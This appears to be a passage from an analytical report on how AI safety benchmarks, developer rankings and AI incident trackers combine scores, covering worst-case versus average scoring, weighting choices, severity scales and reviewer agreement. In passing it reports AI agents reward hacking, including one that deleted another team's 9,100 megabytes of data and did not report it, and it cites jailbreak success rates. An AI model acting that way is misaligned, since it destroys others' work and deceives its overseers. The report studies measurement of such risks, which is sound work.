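| Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 3.7 Flash | 0.11 | 13.45 |

A model loses its lead only if its score drops more than its rival's by a margin larger than the lead. GLM 5.2 dropped 21.77 points and Grok 4.5 dropped 18.12. The difference of 3.65 was more than GLM's lead of 2.31, so GLM finished 1.34 behind. Models with similar averages mostly had similar drops, so only close pairs swapped. Of the 153 pairs, 19 had averages within 2.5 points of each other, and all five swaps were among those 19.

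Some of these leads meant little in the first place. With 1,188 items scored from 0 to 100, the standard error of a simple average can be as high as 1.5 points (50/√1,188), so Llama's 0.07-point lead over Gemma, a Google model, is a tie. In the worst case, however, Llama trails Gemma by 14 points, a real difference that can't be inferred from the averages.

### What the worst case measures

The lowest of five results tends to be low even for a fairly reliable model, so a large drop doesn't prove a hidden weakness. If a model handles 90% of altered requests safely and its failures are spread at random, it handles all five versions of an item safely only 0.9^5 = 59% of the time, so its worst-case score is 59. If it instead fails every version of the same tenth of the items, its worst-case score is 90.

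The drop therefore depends on how widely a model's failures are spread across items. Gemma tends to fail on the same items each time, while Llama is more likely to refuse one version of a request and answer another. The two are about equally likely to give a harmful answer to someone who asks once, but Llama is much more likely to give one to someone who keeps rephrasing, so the worst-case score is more useful for assessing deliberate misuse.

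Using the minimum also magnifies mistakes in the test. When a human rater compared 96 altered items with the originals, 83% still tested the same harm, but only 67% of the manipulation items did. If one of the five versions has become a different request, averaging dilutes the error, but the minimum may be that version's score alone.

The worst-case score is still an average over items, so good results on some items can offset terrible results on others. Switching from the rewordings alone to the simulated jobs alone reverses the order of 19 of the 153 pairs of models, almost four times as many as switching between the two rules does. Alibaba's Qwen 3.7 Flash comes fifth on the rewordings, with 80.3, and thirteenth on the simulated jobs, with 64.3.

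It also ranks thirteenth on the combined average. The two halves have equal weight, but scores range more widely on the simulated jobs (38 to 93) than on the rewordings (51 to 87), so the jobs have more influence on the ranking.

### The tests behind a company's total

The dashboard also ranks nine companies. Each company's total is the plain average of its four category scores, and each category score is the average of the tests in it. In the worst-case view, the companies score as follows:

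| Company | Weapons of mass destruction | Cyber offence | Loss of control | Harmful manipulation | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 85.7 | 73.3 | 75.4 | 59.8 | 73.5 |
| OpenAI | 82.4 | 67.9 | 64.4 | 55.4 | 67.5 |
| xAI | 65.4 | 71.2 | 60.2 | 41.4 | 59.6 |
| Z.ai | 62.8 | 61.1 | 65.0 | 48.1 | 59.3 |
| Google | 60.9 | 52.3 | 52.9 | 37.4 | 50.9 |
| Alibaba | 53.6 | 47.8 | 52.9 | 39.1 | 48.3 |
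| Meta | 37.5 | 34.3 | 32.5 | 31.3 | 33.9 |
| DeepSeek | 29.2 | 23.5 | 38.8 | 35.0 | 31.6 |
| Mistral | 9.4 | 10.2 | 25.2 | 26.7 | 17.9 |

High scores also offset low ones within categories. Google's 60.9 for weapons of mass destruction is the average of two tests. Its models score 97.2 on direct requests for chemical or biological harm, the best result of any company, but 24.6 on requests for help specific enough to be of practical use. The second result is arguably more important, but readers can't infer it from the category score.

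A test also counts for less when its category contains more tests. Loss of control and manipulation each make up a quarter of the total score. The loss-of-control score comes from a single set of multiple-choice questions about power, survival and siding with other AI systems, while the manipulation score comes from eleven tests. The loss-of-control test therefore counts eleven times as much as a manipulation test of whether the model agrees to persuade people for an unethical purpose.

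Z.ai, the Chinese developer of the GLM models, is 0.3 points behind xAI, and almost any change to the scoring method reverses their order. If all 17 tests counted equally, Z.ai would lead by 53.1 to 50.6. It would also lead if the total were the lowest category score, by 48.1 to 41.4. If the average scores of each company's two models replaced the worst-case scores, it would lead by 81.3 to 79.4.

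Leaving a test out can matter as much as weighting it. Emmerson and colleagues exclude a test of whether models refuse legitimate security questions because it doesn't reflect the risk of cyber offence. A model that refused every request would fail the test but give attackers no help. If they averaged the test into the cyber category, xAI would overtake Anthropic by 72.6 to 68.6, since Anthropic's models refuse more legitimate requests. The exclusion is reasonable for an index of risk, but a buyer who also needs a model for security work would want to see both numbers.

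### Marking capable models down

A dangerous answer from a capable model can do more damage than one from a weak model. The dashboard lets users allow for this with a slider, which sets the weight w in a geometric mean:

score(w) = s^(1−w) × (100 − c)^w

Here s is the safety score and c is the model's capability, from an index by the testing firm Artificial Analysis. At w = 0 only safety counts, and at w = 1 only lack of capability does. The ranking can depend entirely on where the user puts the slider. Imagine a strong model with a safety score of 88 and a capability of 60, and a weak one with 72 and 30:

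| Weight on capability | Strong model | Weak model |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 88.0 | 72.0 |
| 0.1 | 81.3 | 71.8 |
| 0.26 | 71.5 | 71.5 |
| 0.5 | 59.3 | 71.0 |
| 1 | 40.0 | 70.0 |

The crossing point comes from setting the two scores equal and taking logarithms:

(1 − w) × ln(88/72) = w × ln(70/40)

w = 0.201/(0.201 + 0.560) ≈ 0.26

Which model ranks as safer depends on whether w is 0.2 or 0.3, and the data give no basis for choosing between those weights. Letting users set the weight with the slider is better than using a hidden fixed weight. More seriously, the formula penalizes capability even when a model never fails. With w at 0.5, a model with perfect safety and a capability of 60 scores 63.2, while a model with a safety score of 60 and a capability of 30 scores 64.8 and ranks as less risky.

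Multiplying the shortfall in safety by capability avoids this, because a model that never fails then has a risk of zero. The strong model in the table gets (100 − 88) × 60 = 720 and the weak one (100 − 72) × 30 = 840, so the strong model is less risky. This treats the safety score as a success rate and assumes that the harm from each failure is proportional to capability. Harm may well grow faster than that, and if it grows with capability raised to a power above about 1.22, the weak model is less risky. Researchers could look for evidence about how harm grows with capability, whereas no experiment could find the right value of w.

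### Calibration against virology

The Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, takes the simpler approach of an equal average. As the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #66* explains, its Risk Index runs from 0 to 100, with lower scores safer, and averages six tests:

- whether a model answers virology questions that could help make a pathogen
- how easily attackers can jailbreak it when it acts as an agent
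- how overconfident it is on difficult academic questions
- how easily pressure makes it give false answers
- how much it deceives in text-based scenarios
- how often it takes deliberately harmful actions in text adventure games

At the launch in late 2025, Claude Opus 4.5 had the best score, 33.6, and Gemini 3 Pro came ninth.

Each test has a weight of one sixth, so a 30-point improvement in calibration, meaning how well a model's stated confidence matches its accuracy, cancels a 30-point deterioration in refusing virology questions. Two invented models show the effect:

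| Model | Virology | Overconfidence | Each of the other four tests | Risk Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 70 | 40 | 40.0 |
| B | 45 | 30 | 40 | 39.2 |

Model B ranks as safer although its virology score is more than four times as bad. Its better score on overconfidence offsets the virology score, as the proof about weighted averages predicts. A hard gate on the virology test would prevent this. Overconfidence is a hazard, for example in medical advice, but reducing it doesn't make a model less useful to someone who wants to make a pathogen.

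A gain in knowledge can even lower the Risk Index. A model that is 80% confident on average and right 20% of the time is overconfident by 60 points, on a simple measure that subtracts accuracy from confidence. If a new version is equally confident and refuses no more often, but is right half the time, its overconfidence falls to 30 points and its Risk Index falls by 5 points.

Concordia AI, which runs a monitoring platform in China, gives models from 15 developers a separate Risk Index for each of cyber offence, biological risks, chemical risks and loss of control, so a good chemical result can't offset a bad biological one. It also lists the models for which no other model is both more capable and less safe, which doesn't require weighting capability against safety. Both models in the slider example would be on the list, and the choice between them would stay open.

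The platform reported that the highest index rose 17% for chemical risks and 50% for loss of control over a year. Comparing those percentages makes sense only if both indices are ratio scales, where zero means no risk.

### Counting failures without severity

Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched in December 2026, has no overall score on its front page. The security company reports each of its 17 benchmarks separately and accounts for severity by sorting them into catastrophic and general risks. Biological misuse and sycophancy (excessive flattery), for example, have separate scores under different headings.

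The numbers within each benchmark are failure rates. For reward hacking, in which an agent cheats to complete an ordinary task, the tracker gives the share of runs with cheating, averaged over 25 scenarios. A run counts the same whether the agent faked a test result or destroyed someone's work. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes an agent that had to free up space in a shared store, deleted 9,100 megabytes that another team was still using, and did not report it. An agent that did this in 2% of runs would rank above one that took a harmless shortcut in 8%.

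The headline of Cawley (2026), *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, contains a defence of the plain count, which is that cheating when little is at stake is a warning about what a model will do when more is at stake. On this view, the rate of cheating measures a disposition, and the damage done in the test is irrelevant. This is plausible, but it needs evidence that models that cheat more on harmless tasks also cheat more on dangerous ones.

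A rate has a clear unit, so readers can use it to calculate the risk from repeated attempts, which they cannot do with a letter grade or a rank. Gray Swan puts the chance that a single attempt will break a model's safeguards against helping with chemical weapons at 1.4% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 5.7% for Gemini 4 Neon. If attempts are independent, an attacker who makes 50 of them has a 51% chance of succeeding at least once against GPT-6.2 Astra and a 95% chance against Gemini 4 Neon. The fourfold difference per attempt shrinks to less than twofold over 50 attempts, and neither model looks safe against a persistent attacker.

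### Grades for developers

The Future of Life Institute, an American nonprofit, combines expert ratings of companies' conduct in its *AI Safety Index* (2026). Seven experts graded nine developers in six domains. The institute averaged the experts' grades within each domain and then averaged the domains, on a scale where an A is 4.0 and an F is 0. Anthropic came first in the summer edition with 2.66, a C+, despite a D+ for existential safety, which covers plans for keeping highly advanced AI under control. If the overall grade were the lowest domain grade, Anthropic and OpenAI would both get a D+, Google DeepMind a D and the other six an F. That rule would show each company's weakest grade but hide most of the differences between companies.

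Z.ai ranks fifth with 0.88 and Alibaba Cloud sixth with 0.87, although Alibaba's letter grades are slightly better. The two companies have the same letters in five domains, and in the sixth, governance, Alibaba has a D− and Z.ai an F. Z.ai's unrounded scores must therefore be higher in at least one other domain. A single expert can also change a company's total by about 0.01. If five experts grade a domain and one of them raises a company from D− to D, an increase of 0.3, the company's total rises by 0.3/5/6 = 0.01.

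OpenAI's score of 2.28 appears as a C in the results table but as a C+ in the text. A C+ starts at 2.3, so the table is right, and OpenAI missed the higher grade by 0.02. One input to the index is a set of test results from the Center for AI Safety, so choices made in one ranking can carry over into another.

### When a new rule changes the order

If one company scores at least as well as another in every category, no method of combining the scores can rank it lower, provided that a better result never lowers the total. One company is at least as good in every category in 31 of the 36 pairs in EuroSafeAI's table. Anthropic leads in all four categories, so it comes first with any weights. Gray Swan highlights three results, for chemical misuse, biological misuse and reward hacking. GPT-6.2 Astra, GPT-6.2 Sol and Gemini 4 Neon come in that order on each, so they would also keep that order in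 a combined score. Safety results are often correlated in this way, presumably because a developer that trains its models carefully against one kind of misuse does so against others.

The remaining pairs differ in how firmly they are ordered. One way to test them is to move weight gradually from the average to the weakest category:

total = (1 − t) × average + t × lowest category

The score equals the published total at t = 0 and the lowest category score at t = 1. Z.ai overtakes xAI once t exceeds 0.04, so their order is close to arbitrary. Alibaba overtakes Google only when t exceeds 0.60, so Google stays ahead unless the weakest category counts for more than all the others combined. OpenAI ranks above both xAI and Z.ai at every value of t.

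Gilda and Gilda (2026), in *Position*, argue that evaluators should always declare a setting of this kind. They describe a family of rules that sort each system's scores from best to worst and attach weights to positions in that order instead of to particular tests. Equal weights give the average, and putting all the weight on the last position gives the minimum. They recommend the minimum for safety-critical uses. For other uses, they object mainly to averaging without justification.

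The Korean benchmark *KSAFE-MM* offers evidence on how the rule for combining two judges' verdicts affects a ranking. Kim, An and colleagues (2026) tested 12 models with harmful requests that included images. Two AI models judged each answer, which counted as unsafe if either judge said so. Kim and colleagues also recalculated the results with each judge alone and with a rule that both must agree. They call the ranking "highly stable", and the most and least vulnerable models stayed the same under all four rules.

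The middle of the ranking moved more than that description suggests. Kim and colleagues report Kendall's τ, a measure of agreement between two rankings, and the share of pairs that swap is (1 − τ)/2. The results compare with EuroSafeAI's like this:

| Ranking | Change of rule | Pairs that swap |
|---|---|---|
| EuroSafeAI, 18 models | Average to worst case | 5 of 153 (3%) |
| EuroSafeAI, 18 models | Rewordings to simulated jobs | 19 of 153 (12%) |
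| EuroSafeAI, 9 companies | Average to lowest category | 2 of 36 (6%) |
| Korean benchmark, culture-specific requests | Either judge to both judges | 5 of 66 (8%) |
| Korean benchmark, general requests | Either judge to both judges | 16 of 66 (24%) |

Close scores help explain the last row. On the general requests, eight of the 12 models had between 35% and 45% of their answers judged unsafe, so small changes were enough to reorder them. One judge was also much stricter than the other on these requests. It flagged 33.1% of answers on its own, out of 37.9% that either judge flagged, so the "either" rule mostly reproduced the strict judge's ranking. When both judges had to agree, an answer counted as unsafe only if the lenient judge also flagged it.

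Larger reversals occur when the tests measure very different skills. Gilda and Gilda recomputed a Stanford leaderboard of 22 models on five tests of capability, not safety. Switching from the average to the lowest score moved Claude 3.5 Sonnet from fifth place to twelfth, because it scored only 0.28 on a set of olympiad mathematics problems. Spearman's correlation between the two rankings was 0.87 (1 means identical rankings), compared with 0.99 for EuroSafeAI's 18 models.

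The two studies aren't quite comparable because they define "worst" differently. Gilda and Gilda use a model's lowest score on any test, so their measure depends on one result. EuroSafeAI takes the lowest score on each item and then averages these hundreds of minimums, which reduces the effect of any single one.

On a larger leaderboard of 54 models and ten tests, the top five models by average score and the top five by lowest score had no model in common. Differences in the tests' scales explain part of this, so it is limited evidence against averaging. One of the ten tests is translation, scored by how closely the wording matches a reference text. Good translations can differ in wording, so even strong models get low marks. The top models' weakest result was 0.26, on this test, while several other tests had top scores above 0.85. Ranking models by their lowest score therefore mostly ranks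 them by translation. Taking the minimum of several safety tests, like taking the maximum of several hazard ratings, requires matching scales, because otherwise the test with the harshest marking determines the result.

Replacing one kind of average with another usually changes a ranking very little. *Lost in Aggregation* (Tschalzev, Lüdtke and colleagues, 2026) compared ways of ranking 27 machine-learning models on 51 tabular datasets. Average rank, win rate and Elo (a rating system from chess) gave nearly identical orders, and all three reward consistency. A hypothetical model that came sixth on every dataset would rank first overall by Elo and average rank, while one that came first on just over half the datasets and last on the rest would miss the top ten on four of the leaderboard's five main measures.

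Averages can therefore penalize failures heavily. Coming last among 27 models on nearly half the tests lowers a model's standing a lot, while failing one safety test out of 20 lowers it only a little. Because these measures reward the same thing, their agreement is weak evidence that a ranking would stay the same if it were based on the single worst failure.

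## What AI incident trackers record and leave out

Test scores predict how much harm a model might do once people use it. Incident trackers collect reports of harm that AI systems have allegedly done, so their data could in principle help check those predictions. Most of the reports are news articles, which usually give some idea of how severe an incident was but rarely mention how often people used the same system without harm.

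### Ten severity ratings for each incident

The MIT AI Incident Tracker takes its cases from the AI Incident Database, the public collection that CORTEX also uses for its likelihood ratings. *Scalable AI Incident Classification* (Mylius, 2025) describes a program that classifies each case with two requests to Claude Sonnet, a language model from Anthropic. For the first, the model summarises the reports, lists the harms and assigns the incident to a type of risk. For the second, it rates the severity of each harm using only the structured list of harms, because commentary in the original reports had led to wrong classifications. The model also writes a short reason for each decision, which helps people trace its mistakes.

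The ratings cover ten types of harm: physical harm, damage to infrastructure, damage to property, financial loss, environmental damage, toxic content, differential treatment, violations of human or civil rights, harm to democratic norms, and loss of privacy. The MIT AI Risk Repository's *Harm Taxonomy* gives the scale as 1 ("negligible") to 5 ("catastrophic"). The tracker publishes the ten ratings separately, with no total. Mylius doesn't claim the levels are equivalent across types, so a 4 for financial loss may be less serious than a 4 for physical harm.

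A reader could still add the ratings up or average them. These two incidents are invented:

| Incident | Ratings | Total | Average | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One catastrophe | 5 for physical harm, 1 for the other nine types | 14 | 1.4 | 5 |
| Several minor harms | 2 for five types, 1 for the other five | 15 | 1.5 | 2 |

The catastrophe ranks below the minor harms on both the total and the average. Averaging only the types of harm that occurred puts the catastrophe first, with 5 against 2, but its average would drop to 3.5 if someone discovered that it also caused minor property damage, rated 2. Ranking by the highest rating also puts the catastrophe first, but it requires treating equal ratings as equivalent across types of harm, which Mylius doesn't claim they are. Sorting incidents by one type of harm at a time avoids both problems.

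In spot checks, about 20% of incidents had a severity rating one or two points away from the one a human gave, and one such error could reverse the order of the two totals above. Mylius advises readers to treat trends in the data as illustrative.

One page of the tracker, the MIT AI Risk Repository's *High Severity Multiple Categories*, does combine ratings across types. It shows incidents that caused moderate or severe harm of more than one type, and reports that their number almost doubled from 2023 to 2024. An accident that killed a thousand people but did no other kind of harm would not be included. The doubling is also hard to interpret, because people used AI more in 2024 than in 2023.

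### Why a doubled count may not mean more danger

The number of incidents in a tracker depends on at least three quantities, as Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, point out. In this report's terms:

recorded incidents = exposure × likelihood per use × share of cases recorded

Suppose a tracker recorded 100 incidents involving ChatGPT in one year and 200 in the next. OpenAI (2025) reported more than 800 million weekly ChatGPT users at its developer conference in October 2025, and OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap* (2026) gives 1.2 billion, about 50% more. With that growth in users, the hypothetical incident count would have doubled while recorded incidents per user rose by about a third (2/1.5 ≈ 1.33).

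Even this increase doesn't prove that ChatGPT became more dangerous. Recorded incidents double in every row of this table:

| What else changed | Exposure | Share recorded | Likelihood of harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% more users | × 1.5 | × 1 | × 1.33 per user |
| 50% more users, and a third more of the cases recorded | × 1.5 | × 1.33 | × 1 per user |
| 50% more users, and twice the share of cases recorded | × 1.5 | × 2 | × 0.67 per user |
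| 50% more users, each sending 50% more messages | × 2.25 | × 1 | × 0.89 per message |

The last row is an upper estimate of how much use might have grown. *The Work Now Within Reach* (Friar, 2026) reports that people on individual ChatGPT plans sent roughly 50% more messages a day six months after signing up than in their first month. The average across all users has probably grown less, because new users keep joining.

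The number of users is uncertain. Radar Digital's *OpenAI questioned over number of ChatGPT users* explains that OpenAI's published method can count one person more than once, for example if they have two accounts or visit from two devices without logging in. Duplicates don't affect the comparison if they make up the same share of the total in both years. But it is unclear when OpenAI began to include visitors who don't log in, and the 2026 figure is for OpenAI's "collective" users, who may include users of other products. If either change inflated the growth in users, incidents per user rose by more than a third.

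### What gets into a database

Nobody knows what share of AI harms the databases record. Mengesha and colleagues describe six stages a case must pass through. Someone must detect the harm, attribute it to AI, record it and disclose it. The report must then reach a database, and the case must fit that database's definition of an incident.

Small differences at each of the six stages multiply. If 80% of cases pass each stage, 26% reach the database (0.8^6), but if 50% pass, only 1.6% do. Two equally common harms could therefore differ 17-fold in recorded incidents. Mengesha and colleagues expect a shocking chatbot reply that goes viral in the United States to get into a database easily, but not a credit-scoring model that penalises certain postcodes in a country where few people speak English. A likelihood rating based on incident counts, like the one in CORTEX, partly measures how newsworthy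 a harm is.

The databases also count incidents differently. The AI Incident Database had 1,460 incidents when Mengesha and colleagues examined it, and the OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor had 9,218. Human editors review submissions to the AI Incident Database. The OECD's monitor uses language models to sort clusters of news articles and covers only four days at a time, so it may record a second incident if a newspaper returns to a case a week later.

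Mengesha and colleagues searched both databases for US cases in which chatbots encouraged self-harm or suicidal thoughts, or failed to discourage them:

| What they counted | 2024 | 2025 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| OECD monitor: matching entries | 8 | 77 | 9.6 times |
| OECD monitor: individual cases, without duplicates and general articles | 1 | 3 | 3 times |
| AI Incident Database: matching entries | 2 | 12 | 6 times |
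| AI Incident Database: estimated instances of harm in those entries | 2 | 10,014–110,025 | 5,000–55,000 times |

Two entries account for almost all of the growth in the last row. One concerns OpenAI's statement about how many of its users show signs of suicidal thoughts, and the other an assessment of chatbot characters that appeared to promote self-harm and other dangers. Neither describes a single event. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) lists as an unsettled question whether repeated occurrences of the same failure are one incident or many. Definitions also differ on whether to count harm that could have happened but didn't.

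### Separating exposure from likelihood

Mengesha and colleagues propose a way to interpret trends despite these gaps. An analyst starts with a precise question of the form "Among [these people or systems] that [are exposed in this way], how many [harmful events] per [period]?" The analyst then estimates harm and exposure separately for two periods, from direct measurements if they exist and otherwise from partial sources or expert opinion. If the plausible range for an estimate spans more than a factor of 100, the analyst should give no estimate. Dividing the growth in harm by the growth in exposure gives the trend in harm per use, and the two trends together determine a label:

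| Label | Harm per use | Exposure | Suggested response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Escalating | Rising | Rising or flat | Urgent attention |
| Mitigating | Falling or flat | Rising | Close monitoring |
| Concentrating | Rising or flat | Falling | Protection for those still exposed |
| Receding | Falling | Falling or flat | Continue as before |

If the evidence can't establish both trends, the result is "unclassifiable". In the ChatGPT example, the label would be Escalating if the database recorded the same share of cases in both years, and Mitigating if that share doubled. A database that records 1% of cases in both years still gives the right growth rate, but news coverage of chatbots and suicide has not been constant.

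For their main case study, Mengesha and colleagues therefore used the databases only for a lower limit and estimated the harm from usage data. They calculated that the number of weekly US chatbot users grew from about 34 million in January 2024 to 243 million in December 2025. OpenAI had reported that about 0.15% of its users in a given week have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. Applying that rate to all chatbots gives about 4 million such conversations in 2024 and 12 million in 2025. OpenAI had also published data on how well its models respond to difficult conversations of this kind. From these data, Mengesha and colleagues estimated that 60% of responses were undesirable until July 2025, 20% in August and September, and 8% after that. Multiplying the conversations by these rates gives 2.4 million harmful conversations in 2024 and 4 million in 2025.

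Harm grew by a factor of 1.7 and exposure by a factor of 3, so harm per conversation fell by almost half, from 60% to 33%. The label is Mitigating. In a simulation that allowed for errors of up to a factor of 2 in the harm estimates and 1.5 in the exposure estimates, the probabilities were 59% for Mitigating, 10% for Escalating and 32% for unclassifiable.

This evidence is weaker than it looks, because the harm estimate is the exposure estimate multiplied by OpenAI's failure rates. The fall in harm per conversation comes almost entirely from those rates, which describe difficult conversations with OpenAI's models. Ordinary conversations may go wrong less often. Other companies' chatbots may not have improved as much, and OpenAI's share of chatbot use fell from around 80% to around 60% over the two years. Mengesha and colleagues acknowledge that using ChatGPT to represent every chatbot could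 hide differences, for example among teenagers, who feature in most of the well-known suicide cases.

The estimated number of harmful conversations rose by 1.6 million, even though the label "mitigating" sounds reassuring. Mengesha and colleagues warn that a label contains no information about the scale of harm and that readers should always see the estimates behind it. The label also omits severity, since a poor answer to a passing remark counts the same as one that preceded a suicide. An analyst could include severity by asking a separate question about deaths.

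The method fails for many deliberate harms. It could not classify cyberattacks or deepfake scams, partly because attackers don't announce their attempts and most failed attempts go unreported. An unclassifiable result is still more useful than a trend based on news coverage, because it shows which data to collect.

### Weighting attacks by downloads and citations

When usage figures are missing, researchers can try to infer exposure from public data. Foundjem, Tidjon and colleagues (2025) did this for attacks on machine-learning models in *Multi-Agent Framework for Threat Mitigation and Resilience in AI–Based Systems*. They collected 93 threats, with 55 from research papers, 26 from MITRE ATLAS, a public catalogue of attacks, and 12 from the AI Incident Database. To weight the number of attacks by deployment, they used academic citations and downloads of software packages, models and containers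 (ready-to-run bundles of software). They converted each measure to standard deviations from its mean, averaged the results and rescaled them to run from 0 to 1.

Leaving out one measure at a time moved none of the top five by more than one place, so the ranking doesn't depend on any single measure. This check cannot detect an error that all the measures share. Download counts miss the most widely used AI systems, such as ChatGPT, whose model nobody downloads. They also don't measure how many people use a model, since one company may download a model once and serve it to millions of people, while an automated test may download another every hour without serving any users.

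Citations partly measure the same academic attention as the number of attacks, because researchers tend to attack well-known models and most of the 93 threats come from research papers.

The rescaled weights also have no true zero, so dividing attacks by them cannot give a rate per use. If the least-deployed model gets a weight of 0, multiplying by that weight removes all the attacks on that model. A rough estimate of the number of users would at least have a clear meaning, even if it could be wrong by a factor of ten.

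### PointGuard's single score

PointGuard AI, a security company, publishes a single score for each incident in its tracker, the *AI Security Severity Index (AISSI)*. The score is a weighted average of five ratings from 0 to 10. Criticality is how important and sensitive the affected systems and data are. Propagation is how easily the problem spreads, exploitability is how far the threat has progressed from theory to real attacks, and supply chain is how much the risk depends on outside software. Business impact is the operational, financial, regulatory and reputational harm that has occurred by the time of the report.

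Because business impact has a weight of 25%, the worst possible realised harm adds only 2.5 points to the score. The other four ratings can add up to 7.5 points without any realised harm at all. These ratings are for two invented incidents:

| Metric | Weight | Attack on a hospital's own dosing software kills patients | Flaw in widely shared software, fixed before anyone exploits it |
|---|---|---|---|
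| Criticality | 25% | 9 | 9 |
| Propagation | 20% | 0 | 10 |
| Exploitability | 15% | 10 | 5 |
| Supply chain | 15% | 0 | 10 |
| Business impact | 25% | 10 | 0 |
| Score | | 6.25 | 6.50 |

The flaw that harmed nobody ranks above the attack that killed patients. The hospital attack's score of 10 for business impact is also generous, because PointGuard's definition doesn't mention deaths or injuries, which count only through business consequences such as lawsuits or fines.

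An index with weights like these might work well as a measure of urgency, because a security team deciding what to fix can't undo the harm at the hospital but can prevent a flaw from spreading to thousands of companies. PointGuard also recommends the index for communicating severity to executives, and says that it emphasises "observed evidence over hypothetical worst-case outcomes". But an executive who sees PointGuard's sample score of 7.4 can't tell from it whether anything bad has happened. Publishing business impact beside the other four ratings would make that clear.

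### Separate triggers for an international response

Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, propose a system without any total for deciding when an AI incident needs an international response. Assessors go through eight criteria in order:

1. Was AI a cause of the incident? If not, they discard it.
2. Do existing laws exclude this kind of incident, such as military use? If so, they discard it.
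3. Did the AI help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, did someone steal a model, or did its developer lose control of it? If so, they escalate the incident at once, even if nobody has confirmed any harm.
4. Does the incident share a root cause with earlier ones? If so, they assess the whole cluster together.
5. What type of harm occurred, and did its severity reach 4 or 5 on a five-point scale?
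6. Does containing the incident require several countries to cooperate? If so, and the severity is at least 4, they escalate it.
7. Has permanent damage in one country affected others?
8. Was it a near miss that revealed a weakness elsewhere? If so, they send an alert.

A stolen model would trigger the third criterion even if it had caused no damage, and low ratings elsewhere could not cancel that. Gomez and colleagues tried the criteria on ten incidents, most of them real. Five led to escalation, two to an alert and three to no action.

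One of the discarded cases was an alleged plot in India to use the poison ricin. The authorities had not confirmed that AI was involved, so the case never reached the questions about severity. Asking the questions in sequence prevents a high score on one from offsetting a low score on another, but an uncertain answer to an early question can exclude a serious case.

Separate thresholds can also miss harm that is spread across categories. The test included sexualised deepfakes made with the chatbot Grok and psychological harm to chatbot users. On the written severity scale, both scored 3 in several categories but 4 in none, and the system has no rule for combining categories. Yet Gomez and colleagues record both as passing the severity threshold when assessed as clusters, which is hard to explain unless the assessors went beyond the written scale. Adding up the ratings would have captured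 the combined harm, but would also have let low ratings offset high ones. An additional trigger, such as a rating of 3 in at least three categories, would capture it without that drawback.

The result also depends on what counts as one incident. At its peak, Grok produced about 6,700 of the images an hour. Gomez and colleagues rate the severity of a single image at 2 or 3 and that of the whole series at 4 or 5, so a tracker could record thousands of minor incidents or one severe one. They group cases by root cause, following EU regulations that require banks and other financial firms to combine related computer failures. Grouping cases this way would also counter the "accident splitting" that the UK Ministry of Defence warns about.

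Some harms have no beginning or end. For example, OpenAI has estimated that about 0.07% of its weekly users show possible signs of psychosis or mania. A trigger for cross-border harm would always be active for such a condition, and therefore useless. Gomez and colleagues suggest copying banks, which monitor fraud losses against a baseline and escalate when they exceed a set tolerance.

For AI, the tolerance would need to cover both the rate and the number of people affected. If the rate stays at 0.07% while weekly users grow from 800 million to 1.2 billion, the number of people affected rises from 560,000 to 840,000. That increase of 280,000 people would not breach a limit on the rate alone, while a limit on the number alone could be breached just because more people use the product. Monitoring both requires continuous usage data, which Gomez and colleagues note are available mainly to developers.

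## Studies of the people and models who assign and read scores

Even with a perfect formula, an incident's score can depend on who rates it, since one assessor may give it a severity of 2 and another a 4. Readers can also take a score to mean more than it does. Researchers have tested both how scores are assigned and how they are read, though the tests that involve AI are small.

### Two experts and ten incidents

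MIT's incident tracker gets its severity ratings from a language model. A pilot study in MIT's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) checked how closely such ratings match people's, and how closely people's ratings match each other. Two reviewers with backgrounds in AI research separately read the reports on ten incidents, two from each of the three most common risk domains and one from each of the other four. They followed the same written instructions as the language model and used no outside knowledge. For each incident, each reviewer rated the severity of ten types of harm, for a total of 100 ratings per reviewer, and chose one of the EU AI Act's risk levels, from minimal to unacceptable.

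MIT measured their agreement with quadratic weighted kappa. This statistic squares the difference between two ratings of the same item, so a gap of three levels counts nine times as much as a gap of one. It then compares the average with what chance would produce:

weighted kappa = 1 − (average squared difference between the two ratings of each item) / (average squared difference if the ratings were paired at random)

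A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means agreement no better than chance, and a negative value means agreement worse than chance. On a common scale, the two reviewers' agreement was "fair" for severity (kappa of 0.31) and "moderate" for the EU risk level (0.56).

A kappa of 0.31 doesn't mean that the reviewers gave the same rating 31% of the time. In this invented example, reviewer 1 rates ten harms, and reviewer 2 disagrees about only one of them:

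| | Reviewer 1 | Reviewer 2, small disagreement | Reviewer 2, large disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eight harms | 1 each | 1 each | 1 each |
| Ninth harm | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| Tenth harm | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Identical ratings | | 90% | 90% |
| Weighted kappa | | 0.94 | 0.40 |

In the last column, the reviewers disagree about whether a serious harm happened at all. Most incidents cause only a few of the ten types of harm, so many of the 100 ratings in the pilot were probably 1s. A few large disagreements could therefore account for much of the low kappa, and these matter most to anyone ranking incidents.

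The result is imprecise. The 100 severity ratings come from only ten incidents, and a reviewer who misreads one report may get several of its ratings wrong. The EU risk level has only ten ratings, so changing one moves the share of exact matches by ten percentage points. With two reviewers, nobody can tell whether one was unusually strict. MIT suggests that the reviewers differed in experience, that some reports were incomplete and that the categories require judgment.

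Averaging scores from more reviewers would make the result more reliable. If 0.31 is the reliability of one reviewer, the standard formula for the reliability of an average of k reviewers is 0.31k/(1 + 0.31(k − 1)), so reaching 0.8 takes nine reviewers. Averaging cancels random differences between reviewers, but it doesn't correct a misunderstanding they all share. Averaging also treats the steps between severity levels as equal, as does weighted kappa when it squares the differences.

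### Eight language models against the consensus

The reviewers then discussed their disagreements and agreed on a consensus rating for each item. MIT compared the ratings of eight language models with this consensus. On severity, several models matched the consensus at least as closely as the reviewers had matched each other, and Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemma 3 27B and Kimi K2.5 matched it most closely. On the EU risk level, four of the eight had a negative kappa, which means they agreed with the consensus less than would be expected by chance. MIT thinks the models had trouble distinguishing the definitions of the levels.

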